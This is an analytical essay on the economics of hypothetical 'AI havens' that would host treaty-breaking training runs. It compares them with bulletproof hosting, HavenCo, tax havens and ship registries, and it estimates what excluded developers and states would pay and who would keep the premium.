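MaxiDed's prices are now at least eight years old, and the market has changed. On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a host whose customers included ransomware gangs and sellers of stolen data. In November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, the company of the Russian host Alexander Volosovik, known online as "yalishanda". *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by Intel 471, a security firm that monitors criminal forums, reports that a customer complained in late April 2026 that Volosovik's service had been down for several days. It also describes a Russian court record showing that he had appealed against house arrest in a case about payment fraud.

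Volosovik's customers left, and newer hosts took over parts of the market. If hosts are that easy to replace, a crackdown should raise prices only briefly, but the case does not show how prices moved. It is also an example of a host failing because of its own government, which had tolerated the business for years.

Recent cases provide more evidence about who pays these hosts than about how much they pay. In October 2026 the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host that had advertised its services for "all illegal/black hat activities" (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). According to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, one Russian drug marketplace provided nearly 44% of the direct payments that Virtualine received in 2026, an extortion scheme provided nearly 17%, and ransomware accounted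 for less than 5% (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

Virtualine therefore depended on a few large customers, while MaxiDed had thousands of small ones. A large customer has more to lose if its server disappears, but it can bargain harder. TRM Labs doesn't consider Virtualine closed, because losing a web address doesn't necessarily cut customers off from their servers.

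Criminals also differ in how long they need a server to last. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting Services Used by Criminals* distinguishes customers who need a machine briefly, for example to send phishing emails, from those who need durable hosting for their core operations. MaxiDed mainly served the first kind, at a markup of 40% to 54%. Earlier anecdotal reports put bulletproof prices far above ordinary ones, which could be consistent with MaxiDed's markup if those reports concerned durable hosting. A developer training a model would need durable hosting, so MaxiDed's markup probably understates what reliable protection costs.

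### HavenCo

HavenCo tried to sell legal protection to respectable customers. Its servers stood on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea about seven miles from the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. Britain didn't recognise it, but mostly left it alone. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) gives the fullest account of the company.

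The founders forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. Garfinkel (2000), in *Welcome to Sealand. Now Bugger Off*, reports that the company had $1 million in seed money and that its chairman predicted $50 million to $100 million in profit by then. The company planned to host online gambling, adult pornography and email that no court could subpoena. It would refuse spam, child pornography and drug money because it feared losing its internet connections on the mainland.

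HavenCo's launch price was $1,500 a month for a server running the Linux operating system, according to McCullagh (2000), in *A Data Sanctuary is Born*. Without the price of a comparable ordinary server at the time, that can't be converted into a premium, but it does show how ambitious the forecast was. If the $65 million was annual revenue:

$65,000,000 ÷ ($1,500 × 12) ≈ 3,600 servers

HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. If each had rented one server at the launch price, annual revenue would have been about $180,000. That customer count is uncertain because Ryan Lackey, a founder, also mentioned gaining ten in a single week of 2001.

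The service was poor. Until January 2001 the platform relied on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Lackey (2003) says in *HavenCo*, a talk he gave after leaving, that five mostly empty racks held all the equipment, although journalists had heard of rooms full of servers. The firm that supplied the main connection then went bankrupt, which cut Sealand off for more than two months. A replacement satellite link was so slow that many customers left.

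Taking payment was another problem. New customers generally had to set up a company and a bank account in another country first, and after that they rarely came back for a server on Sealand. Lackey concluded that sovereignty is worth little without the support of banks. By 2001 HavenCo covered its cash costs, but only because it wasn't paying salaries.

Most of HavenCo's customers also had alternatives. Online gambling was legal in several countries with better internet connections than Sealand's, and Antigua even defended its industry at the World Trade Organization. HavenCo could have charged a high premium only to customers that no ordinary country would accept, and it turned some of those away. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from legally bought discs, playing each disc for only one viewer at a time. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would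 press Britain to act against Sealand.

Sealand's rulers had expected to do well from the business. The plan set aside a third of HavenCo's shares for them and the company's advisers, and HavenCo had also promised them large cash payments. It fell behind on the payments, and relations worsened after a new adviser to the family got involved in late 2001. In November 2002 the family took over HavenCo under an agreement that Lackey says they broke within days. He claimed the company owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes Lackey's account and says he too invested heavily and received almost nothing.

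Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little". The company had rejected every other government's authority, so it had no court to turn to when its host changed the terms. That explains how the founders lost control better than it explains why customers stayed away, since the outages and payment problems came first. A real country with banks and several internet cables would have less trouble with outages and payments, but it would still face the threat of foreign pressure.

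### How far the comparison applies to AI training

Criminal hosting and AI training differ enormously in scale. At the late-2025 median cloud price of $41.24 an hour, 128 B300 servers would rent for:

$41.24 × 730 hours × 128 servers ≈ $3.85 million a month

That is more than MaxiDed took in over its whole existence. A 54% markup on such a cluster would bring in about $2.1 million a month, enough to cover staff, guards and lawyers many times over. MaxiDed's small scale left it little profit, but this would be much less of a problem for an AI haven, which could keep more of any given premium. But compute is one of the largest costs of developing a model, not 1% of revenue, so a developer would resist a markup that a spammer would hardly notice. This pushes the premium down.

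Limited supply pushes the price up. MaxiDed's merchants could rent a server from any of hundreds of companies that had no idea who would use it. A host could hardly assemble a cluster of 128 B300 servers unnoticed, because it draws about 1.8 megawatts in one place and contains some of the most closely controlled chips in the world. Few countries would have both the chips and the will to defy a treaty, so there would be few sellers. But some of the higher price would only compensate the host for the risk of losing its chip supply.

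Difficulty moving to another host could raise or lower what a customer pays. A criminal who loses a server can move to another within days, but a developer in the middle of a training run can't easily find thousands of chips elsewhere, so the host could demand more money. A sensible buyer would foresee this, along with the risk of the host betraying it in other ways, and would offer less at the start or insist on paying in stages. MaxiDed could require payment in advance because its customers were risking only a few weeks' rent.

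Having only a few clients would also weaken the host's position. Losing one customer barely affected MaxiDed, but a haven built for two or three developers could have half its chips idle if one left. A cluster that needs $5 per GPU-hour at full use would then need $10 from the remaining client. But that client could demand a discount for staying, especially if nobody else wanted the chips.

The law affects the price in both directions. Bulletproof hosts risk prison, and part of their markup compensates them for it. In July 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russian hosts over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. A haven's operators would be acting lawfully at home and would need a smaller markup for personal risk, which lowers the price. But a developer shut out by a nearly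 universal treaty would pay more because, unlike HavenCo's gambling sites, it could not go to other countries. The haven would lose that advantage once a second country offered the same service.

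## What is the most an excluded buyer would pay?

A leading American developer could afford 4.5 times the compliant price for one large training run, and a determined state could pay more. Moonshot, one of the best-funded start-ups that export controls exclude, could probably afford about three times the compliant price. Cheaper substitutes, host risk and fear of prosecution would usually keep agreed prices well below these limits.

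For a company, the limit depends on how much the run adds to its profits:

maximum payment = expected profit with the new model − expected profit with the best substitute

The most a company would pay for a training run's compute is the profit it expects from a new model minus the profit it could make from a copy of somebody else's, with the cost of that compute left out of both. If the new model would earn $3 billion and the copy $2 billion, the company would pay at most $1 billion. It also has to be able to raise the money.

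### What a large run costs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending. The estimate covers only compute and power for the final run, about 246 million hours on H100s at roughly $2 an hour. The number of hours is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from vague public statements by xAI. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 114,000 H100s.

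Costs have risen since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, puts a frontier run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. A $500 million run was therefore close to the frontier in mid-2025 but is fairly modest now.

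Compute is only part of the cost of developing a model. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total, research staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. A premium on compute doesn't raise salaries. If $500 million were the cost of the whole project, paying 4.5 times as much for the hardware would raise the total to between $1.3 billion and $1.6 billion.

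Developers also spend far more compute on experiments than on the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Export controls shut Chinese developers out of the compliant market for both experiments and final runs. A treaty that limited only the size of runs would leave most experiments legal, so a developer would need a haven only for the final run.

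The table reprices a $500 million final training run, assuming the whole sum goes to compute. The last two columns show how much the developer's total R&D compute bill would rise if it paid the premium only on that run. The total bill is $2.2 billion if the final run takes 22.6% of it, as at MiniMax, and $5.2 billion if the share is 9.6%, as at OpenAI.

| Multiple of the compliant price | Cost of the run | Extra cost | Rise in R&D compute bill, MiniMax's share | Rise in R&D compute bill, OpenAI's share |
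|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $750m | $250m | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | $1.5bn | $1bn | 45% | 19% |
| 4.5 | $2.25bn | $1.75bn | 79% | 34% |

If the developer with MiniMax's share had to pay 4.5 times the compliant price for its experiments too, the extra cost would be $7.7 billion instead of $1.75 billion. A developer under a treaty would pay the premium on far fewer GPU-hours than a Chinese developer does today, so it could tolerate a much higher premium per hour.

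The first multiple is roughly what smuggled servers cost in mid-2025, the second is roughly what they cost on forward contracts in September 2026, and 4.5 is Bloomberg's estimate for the disputed Moonshot contract. Nobody has recorded a price for 100,000 smuggled chips, and most rents in China have been much closer to American rents.

### What firms could afford

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $630 million a week (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The extra $1.75 billion in the last row of the table is less than three weeks of that. Much of the revenue goes on serving customers, but even if only a third were left, Anthropic would recover the premium if the new model prevented the loss of about eight weeks of sales. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion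 in the third quarter. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but that is a poor guide to what it could pay for a run, because it is several times what Anthropic could have spent on compute in six months.

Moonshot is much smaller. Its revenue was running at just over $300 million a year in June 2026, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026). A run that costs $500 million at the compliant price would take 20 months of that revenue, or seven and a half years of it at 4.5 times the price.

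Investors would have to make up the difference. In July Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. It then approached investors about a new round that would value it at $50 billion before their money came in. The success of its Kimi K3 model was driving the interest. The $50 billion was only what Moonshot was asking, but if a strong model really adds $15 billion to the company's value, a $1.75 billion premium for the next one looks cheap. Moonshot's cash is a firmer limit. A training run at three times the compliant price would use 43% of the July money, and Moonshot also has to pay for staff, experiments and customers' use of its models, so it could hardly pay much more than that.

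Other excluded start-ups had less to spend. Over 12 months ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, so neither could have afforded a $500 million run even at the compliant price. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even China's largest cloud companies invested about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American counterparts, according to UBS figures in *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* (Tom's Hardware).

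### What states could afford

A government can benefit from a model without selling it, so revenue doesn't limit what it would pay. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and the Apollo programme cost about $26 billion, or more than $250 billion today. A run at 4.5 times the compliant price would cost less than a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project. But the United States paid for these programmes during World War II and the Cold War, and few governments could spend on that scale.

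For most states, the practical limit is the cost of building their own data centre. A one-gigawatt centre costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability. A single run needs much less than that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which a 100-megawatt centre would use in about four months:

310,000 MWh ÷ 100 MW = 3,100 hours ≈ 129 days

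At the same cost per megawatt, the smaller centre would cost about $4 billion, or eight times the compliant price of the run, and the state would own it afterwards. A government that could obtain the chips would therefore pay a haven at most eight times the compliant price, or four times if it planned two such runs. If it could get chips only on the grey market, its own centre would cost more and the limit would be higher.

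States also pay to avoid depending on others, as South Africa did when it made fuel from coal. A government that wanted a model for its armed forces would have the same reason to prefer its own machines, so states are more likely to buy smuggled chips than to rent GPU-hours from a haven.

### What buyers would use instead

The remote-access rule forced China's largest technology companies to choose between expensive Nvidia chips and substitutes. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. That would buy about 8,000 B300 servers at $550,000 each, but only about 1,400 at the December price in China. Tencent is now considering moving up to half its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.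 If it lost all access to Nvidia, it would move most of the money. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself.

Reuters's sources also expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If these companies were willing to pay almost any price for Nvidia chips, their budgets would be growing. But large companies also avoid smuggled hardware because they fear American sanctions, so the expected slowdown doesn't show exactly what price they would refuse.

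Domestic chips can hold down the price only while there are enough of them. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, and the new US rules make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made by Samsung or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Each developer that gets domestic chips leaves fewer for the rest, who may then have to pay more for Nvidia's.

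The cost of training on older accelerators sets a clearer limit. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that meeting the same training target costs $8 million to $14 million on H100s and $19 million to $32 million on A100s. A buyer who could get A100s at the ordinary price would therefore pay at most about 2.3 times what legal buyers pay for H100s.

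But if hardware were the only cost, the tripling of A100 prices in China would raise the limit to about seven times. A100s are also impractical for very large training runs. They do about a sixth as much work as H100s, so training a model like Grok 4 in 90 days would take nearly 700,000 of them.

Better training methods can save more than any premium in the table. Epoch AI estimates that new methods for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text, let OpenAI match GPT-4.5's overall performance at about a tenth of the training cost. The cost of the text-learning stage fell from about $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still cost about $2 million. But finding such methods takes many experiments, which also need compute. Rivals can use the same methods on better chips, and the methods make each GPU-hour more valuable to everyone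 who has them. Better methods therefore lower the cost of reaching a given standard, but may not lower what a developer would pay to be ahead.

Copying a stronger model by distillation, which means training on its answers, is cheaper still. In the scenario analysis, matching the previous generation of frontier models by distillation and further training of freely available models costs tens of millions of dollars, falling towards single-digit millions. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. According to one source, Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards. When copying gets harder, a developer's own training runs become more valuable, so it will pay more for compute.

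A buyer can also wait for costs to fall. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If the cost of training a model of a given standard fell as fast, waiting two months would save as much as avoiding a 50% premium, and waiting seven months as much as avoiding a price 4.5 times as high. Training costs may fall more slowly than Roodman's measure, so the waits needed are probably at least this long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

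Waiting costs leading developers more than followers. If Moonshot lost its overseas compute entirely, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. At its June revenue, an extra six months would cost it only about $150 million in sales, though the delay might cost it much more with investors. Anthropic earned over $16 billion in six months, so falling behind for that long would cost it far more. Substitutes therefore lower the most a follower would pay by much more than they lower the most a leader would pay.

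### Why a buyer may pay less abroad

Host risk makes GPU-hours in a haven worth less to a buyer than GPU-hours on the same chips at home. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1.5 billion for the $500 million run on machines it controlled. Suppose also that, abroad, there is a 10% chance that the run stops before it produces a usable model, and a 10% chance that someone steals the finished model and halves its value.

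90% × (90% × $1.5bn + 10% × $0.75bn) ≈ $1.28bn

If the developer pays in advance, its limit falls from 3 times the compliant price to about 2.6 times. If the chance of losing the run is 30%, the limit is only twice the compliant price.

A buyer can offer more if it pays month by month, because it stops paying if the run ends early. If runs that end early do so halfway through on average, the buyer expects to pay 95% of the agreed price, so it can offer $1.35 billion instead of $1.28 billion. It can also save copies of the partly trained model at home. If the host fails, it then loses only a few days' work, as long as it can find other chips to finish the run, which it might not be able to do under a treaty.

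A government other than the host's can cut off a buyer by changing what a data centre may lawfully sell, as happened with Moonshot's Indonesian deal.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take a lot of effort to produce but little space to store. GLM-5.5 is due to have about 3 trillion weights, also called parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 6 terabytes, which could be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 minutes. The buyer can therefore bring its model home easily, but the host, or a spy among its staff, could take a copy just as quickly. Sending the training data abroad is also cheap if it is mostly text, although the buyer may not want to show it to anyone.

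How much a developer would lose from a theft depends on its plans for the model. Moonshot let anyone download K3's weights in July, so if they had leaked during training, it would have lost little more than a head start. A company that sells access to a secret model could lose most of its advantage, and a military model might be worth more to the thief than to the buyer.

Renting compute abroad also has more ordinary drawbacks. Tom's Hardware describes shared machines, limited capacity, queues, and delays caused by distance. Insiders called earlier rentals of Blackwell chips costly and awkward. A tenant has no server to resell when the contract ends. The price of a smuggled server is therefore a poor guide to what the same buyer would pay a haven.

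Moonshot approached European data centres in 2026 mainly for capacity to run its models, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. This fits the idea that buyers are more willing to move small, interruptible jobs abroad, but Moonshot may just have been short of capacity for its customers.

Host risk may matter less to a buyer whose own government is the threat. A Chinese developer that keeps smuggled servers at home is fairly safe from American export control law. But under a treaty that China had signed, the developer could lose its machines and model at home, and its staff could be jailed, so a haven might be safer.

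### How a treaty would change the price

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. If a treaty based on these models limited AI training everywhere, the compute market would differ from today's in several ways.

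A global limit on training runs would shut out American developers too, adding potential buyers who could pay more. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on compute in one quarter as Moonshot raised in July.

Chinese developers can copy American models or wait for better ones because someone else is still training them. If everyone had to stop at the treaty's limit, there would be nothing better to copy and open-weight models would improve more slowly, so a buyer would pay more to go beyond the limit. More efficient methods would lower that price by letting developers do more without breaking the treaty.

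The treaty could track accelerators from the few companies that make them and stop sales to countries that haven't joined. A haven would then have fewer GPU-hours to sell and could charge more for each, but it could serve fewer customers. Chips that developers no longer needed for training might also make compliant rentals cheaper. The haven's percentage premium over those rentals would then rise even if its customers paid no more.

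Under export controls, Moonshot can train a model on banned chips and still sell it openly in over 200 countries and regions, but a model that broke a treaty would be hard to sell to any large company in a member state. If Anthropic's customers couldn't lawfully use its models, it would lose most of its revenue and its reason for paying 4.5 times the compliant price. This sharply lowers both the price that firms would pay and the number that would buy at all. A firm might disguise where its model came from, but it would have to keep that secret through inspections and after unhappy employees left.

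A treaty could penalise buyers of compute as well as sellers. Suppose a company worth $35 billion, as Moonshot was in July, faces a 10% chance that its government will close it down for an illegal run. The expected loss is $3.5 billion, twice the $1.75 billion premium in the last row of the table. The company would have to expect an extra $3.5 billion from the model before it paid a haven anything. More valuable companies would have more to lose, so the richest private buyers might be the easiest to deter.

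The remaining buyers are governments outside the treaty. They don't fear their own police and don't need to sell the model, so neither punishment nor a ban on sales would do much to lower the most they would pay. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who was the best-known supplier on the nuclear black market, sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If AI followed the same pattern, a haven would have a handful of government customers that could pay several times the compliant price, but each would compare the haven's price with the cost of its own data centre.

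## Who keeps the premium?

The premium goes to whoever controls what is scarce. An AI haven would sell permission to train a model together with the chips to do it. If only one country gave permission and it could still buy chips at the ordinary price, that country and its data-centre operators would keep most of the premium. If chips were scarce, chip sellers would take it. If several countries offered both, clients would keep it through lower prices. Countries that already sell lenient rules have many rivals and keep little. Tax havens collect about 20 cents for each dollar of tax that companies avoid through them, and Cameroon officially charges $435 to put its flag on a ship of up to 10,000 gross tonnage.

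### The same prices in three situations

In the earlier example, permitted buyers rent an accelerator for $4 an hour, and a shut-out company would pay up to $10. Suppose $2.50 of the $4 pays for the chip and $1.50 covers everything else, including power, the building, staff and an ordinary profit. Hosting a forbidden run costs another $1 for lawyers, guards and the risk of foreign retaliation. The host therefore needs $5, which leaves up to $5 of the client's $10 for someone to keep.

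If only one country hosts such runs, its operators can still buy chips at the ordinary price, and they have more clients than capacity, a client that refuses to pay $10 will lose its place to one that accepts. The operators can therefore charge about $10 and keep the $5 premium or share it with their government. But the United States could end this by cutting off the chips, and under the remote-access rule, countries that tolerate evasion already risk new licence requirements. An operator that stocked up before a ban would keep earning the premium only until its chips wore out or fell too far behind newer ones.

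The operators of an embargoed host have to buy smuggled chips, and they bid for them against every other excluded buyer. An operator whose clients pay $10 can spend up to three times the ordinary cost on the chip before it loses money:

$10.00 − $1.50 − $1.00 = $7.50

If smuggled chips are scarce enough, bidding pushes their cost to about that level. The $5 then goes to the smugglers, though part of it covers their costs and risks. Prices in Shenzhen have already passed this point. At the September forward price, 2.8 times the US price, the chip would cost $7 per GPU-hour and the operator would keep 50 cents. At the early-December price, 5.9 times the US price, the chip would cost $14.75 per GPU-hour, more than the client would pay for the whole service.

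Now suppose several countries host and can buy enough chips for every client at the ordinary price. If one operator charges $10, another can offer $9 and take its client. The undercutting stops near $5, where hosting is barely profitable, and the client keeps the difference.

| Per GPU-hour | One host, ordinary chip price | One host, smuggled chips | Several hosts, ordinary chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
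| Client pays | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Chip | $2.50 | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Power, building, staff, ordinary profit | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost of hosting a forbidden run | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Left for host country and operator | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Extra income for chip sellers | $0 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Left for client | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |

Competition between hosts helps clients only if there are enough chips. If the hosts together have 10,000 chips and clients want 20,000, no host needs to cut prices, however many countries take part. A government can copy another country's law within weeks, but in November 2026 new server orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks. The first host would therefore have some time before a rival could take its clients.

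### Bargaining with a few large clients

A haven with a handful of clients would negotiate each contract separately. In a simple bargaining model, each side gets what it could have had without a deal, plus a share of whatever the deal adds. If the client has nowhere else to go and the host loses nothing by refusing, an even split of the $5 gives a price of $7.50. If a rival host offers $8, the client won't pay more than that, and an even split of the remaining $3 gives a price of $6.50.

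The host's position gets worse once it has built the data centre. Suppose that leaving the chips idle saves only $1.50 of the $5 cost, made up of 50 cents for power and staff and the $1 for hosting a forbidden run. Any price above $1.50 is then better than no client, and an even split gives:

($1.50 + $10.00) ÷ 2 = $5.75

The host earns only 75 cents above its full cost. If it could rent the idle chips to ordinary customers for $4, it would lose nothing by refusing the shut-out buyer's offer, and the price would go back to $7.50. Sanctions that drove away a host's ordinary customers would therefore weaken its bargaining position with shut-out buyers. A sensible host would sign a multi-year contract before building anything.

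The client has the opposite worry, that the host will raise the price once the model is running there. Suppose a run takes 100 million GPU-hours and the finished model is worth $1 billion to the client, or $10 per GPU-hour. The two sides agree on $7.50. Halfway through, the client has paid $375 million, which it can't get back, and half a run is worth nothing to it. The host now asks for new terms. Finishing is worth $1 billion to the client and costs the host $250 million, so an even split gives:

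($1,000m + $250m) ÷ 2 = $625m for the second half, or $12.50 per GPU-hour

The client pays $1 billion in total and gains nothing. A client that foresaw this would sign only if the first half cost $125 million, or $2.50 per GPU-hour, which would bring the total back to $750 million. But the host needs $5 per GPU-hour, so it would have to carry a loss of $125 million until the second half. A poor country might not be able to finance that, so the two sides might make no deal even though both would gain from one.

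A client that has saved copies of the half-trained model can finish the run elsewhere, if another host exists. If that host charges $8, the first one can't raise its price much above $8 plus the cost of moving. A lone haven could benefit from having a rival, because clients would pay more at the start if they knew they could leave. Concern for its reputation also discourages a host from raising prices mid-run, but less so if it expects a treaty to shut it down within a few years.

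Hosts also take back what they sold when foreign governments pressure them. Ships must register with a country, and tankers carrying sanctioned oil often choose one with weak checks. The Point's *Vessels involved in Black Sea incident not registered in Gambia* (2025) reports that The Gambia's maritime authority said it had cancelled the registrations of two tankers, *Virat* and *Kairos*, on 10 November 2025. The authority said both had registered in breach of its ban on vessels under European, British or American sanctions. According to The Maritime Executive's *Gambia Joins Comoros and Others in False Flag Crackdown* (2025), the country reportedly removed 72 ships over fraudulent certificates.

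Unlike a developer in the middle of a run, a tanker can recover from this quickly. RUSI, a British defence think tank, explains in *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* that a ship removed from one registry can register with another.

### The state and the operator

The host country and the operator share the $5 in the first situation. The split also depends on which is harder to replace. If many firms could run the data centre and the state auctioned a single licence, bidders would offer nearly the whole $5. If only one operator could obtain a large cluster, it could ask several governments for terms and choose the cheapest offer.

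Dharmapala and Hines (2006), in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, explain why small countries generally can't make foreign investors bear a tax. Investors can get the same return elsewhere, so a country that taxes them loses investment until local wages and land prices fall enough to offset the tax. The argument fails where the location itself earns economic rent, as a mine does. If only one country permitted firms to break a treaty, it could tax the rent from that permission, but competition for investors would erode the rent once several countries offered the same thing.

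A state could collect its share in several ways. The table applies each one separately to the $5 of profit. In the last column, a foreign company owns the operator, leases it the chips, and has raised the lease price by $4 per GPU-hour, which leaves $1 of profit in the host country.

| What the state collects | Operator reports $5 profit | Foreign owner moves $4 abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee of $1 per GPU-hour | $1.00 | $1.00 |
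| 20% profit tax | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| 25% shareholding | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| Electricity sold at 10 cents per kWh above cost | $0.18 | $0.18 |

The electricity figure assumes a B300, which accounts for 1.75 of the server's 14 kilowatts. A state can meter power and count chips, so those charges are hard to avoid. Profit is much easier to move abroad. Wier (2024), in *Corporate tax havens and their impact on development*, lists the usual methods: trading with affiliates abroad at distorted prices, borrowing from them at high interest, and placing patents or other intangible assets with them. Tax authorities are supposed to check that such deals use market prices, but the average low-income country has one official working on this. The market price for leasing banned chips to a haven would be hard to establish.

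The state can raise a fixed fee after the operator has built. If clients paid $10 and shutting down saved only $1.50 in running costs, the operator would keep running until the fee reached $8.50. Operators who foresaw this would ask for a low fee, a quick payback or a foreign guarantee before investing. HavenCo's founders had none of these when Sealand's ruling family took over their company.

Most of the money would leave the country if the owners, chips and staff were foreign. Of the $10 the client pays, $2.50 would go to the chip seller and $5 to the operator's owners. If 75 cents of the remaining $2.50 went to local workers and suppliers, and the state collected a $1 licence fee from the owners, the country would receive $1.75, or 17.5% of the price. Only the licence fee is clearly a gain, because the 75 cents pays for power and labour the country could have used for something else.

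Ireland shows how far recorded profit can differ from local income. In 2015, foreign firms there reported $8 of pre-tax profit for every dollar of wages, while Irish firms reported 68 cents, according to *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022). About half of the profits that companies moved to tax havens belonged to groups with American parent companies.

### What tax havens keep

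Tax havens are the best-measured sellers of lenient rules. Tørsløv and colleagues compared how profitable foreign and local firms are in each haven and treated the excess profit of the foreign ones as having been moved there to avoid tax. They estimate that multinationals moved $616 billion in 2015, 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries, with bounds of 22% and 43%. It cost other countries about 9% of their corporate tax, or roughly $194 billion. For every dollar of tax that companies avoided, havens collected about 20 cents:

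20% × $194bn ≈ $39bn, or about 6% of the $616bn

The 20% share is probably more reliable than the total, because if companies had moved a third less profit, both the tax avoided and the tax collected in havens would fall by about a third. Forstater (2018), in *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, warned that the headline figure of nearly 40% makes the revenue at stake sound larger than the findings imply. The $616 billion similarly overstates what havens earn, because companies kept about 94% of it.

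Some of the companies' savings go to advisers. According to Wier, about 324,500 people in the private sector work on transfer pricing (setting the prices that affiliates charge one another). At the average salary of $74,000 he uses, they cost about $24 billion a year, close to 10% of the roughly $250 billion in tax that governments lost in 2019. That estimate includes a lot of routine paperwork unrelated to havens, but it leaves out the lawyers and bankers who also earn money from havens. Roughly, for each dollar of tax avoided, the haven gets 20 cents, advisers perhaps 10 and the company about 70.

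Competition explains much of the low share. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, traced the laws of 48 havens and found that when competition increased, havens passed new laws and copied their neighbours'. Several Pacific havens copied other countries' laws word for word in the 1980s. No haven dominates the market. Ireland, the largest in 2015, received only 17% of the profits shifted to havens.

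Tax havens still kept more than the zero in the third column of the first table, partly because they aren't identical. Laffitte found that a haven twice as far from its customers attracts about half as many of their offshore companies and trusts, so havens near their customers face less competition. Distance matters less for a training run because it sends little data, so AI havens would probably compete more directly. Tax havens also have almost no costs. Booking a billion dollars of profit in Dublin takes a few accountants, so nearly all of the 20 cents is gain. An AI haven would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips before it earned anything.

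Low prices can still bring a small country a lot of money. The Cayman Islands charge $500 to register a trust and $500 a year to keep it registered, and the offshore sector supplied 33% of the government's tax revenue in 2020. Laffitte estimates that becoming a haven raised annual growth in GDP per person by 3.4 percentage points for ten years, leaving GDP per person about 40% higher. GDP overstates the benefit to residents because it includes profits that foreign companies only book there. But Laffitte found that new havens moved away from farming, which suggests that the local economy changed too. An earlier study by Miethe found no direct link between havens' financial activity and local activity.

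An AI data centre probably wouldn't have the same effect, because it employs few people once it is built, while offshore finance employs local lawyers, accountants and clerks.

### Flags and re-exports

Ship registries sell something close to legal permission. The state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it on the high seas, which limits what other countries can do to it there. Cameroon charges about $174 to make a ship Cameroonian and $261 to register one of 100 to 10,000 gross tonnage, according to *Can Cameroon reclaim its maritime flag after shadow fleet abuse?* from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank. Since December 2025, analysts have linked 100 ships under Cameroon's flag to the Russian part of the "shadow fleet", the group of ships that carry oil for sanctioned countries.

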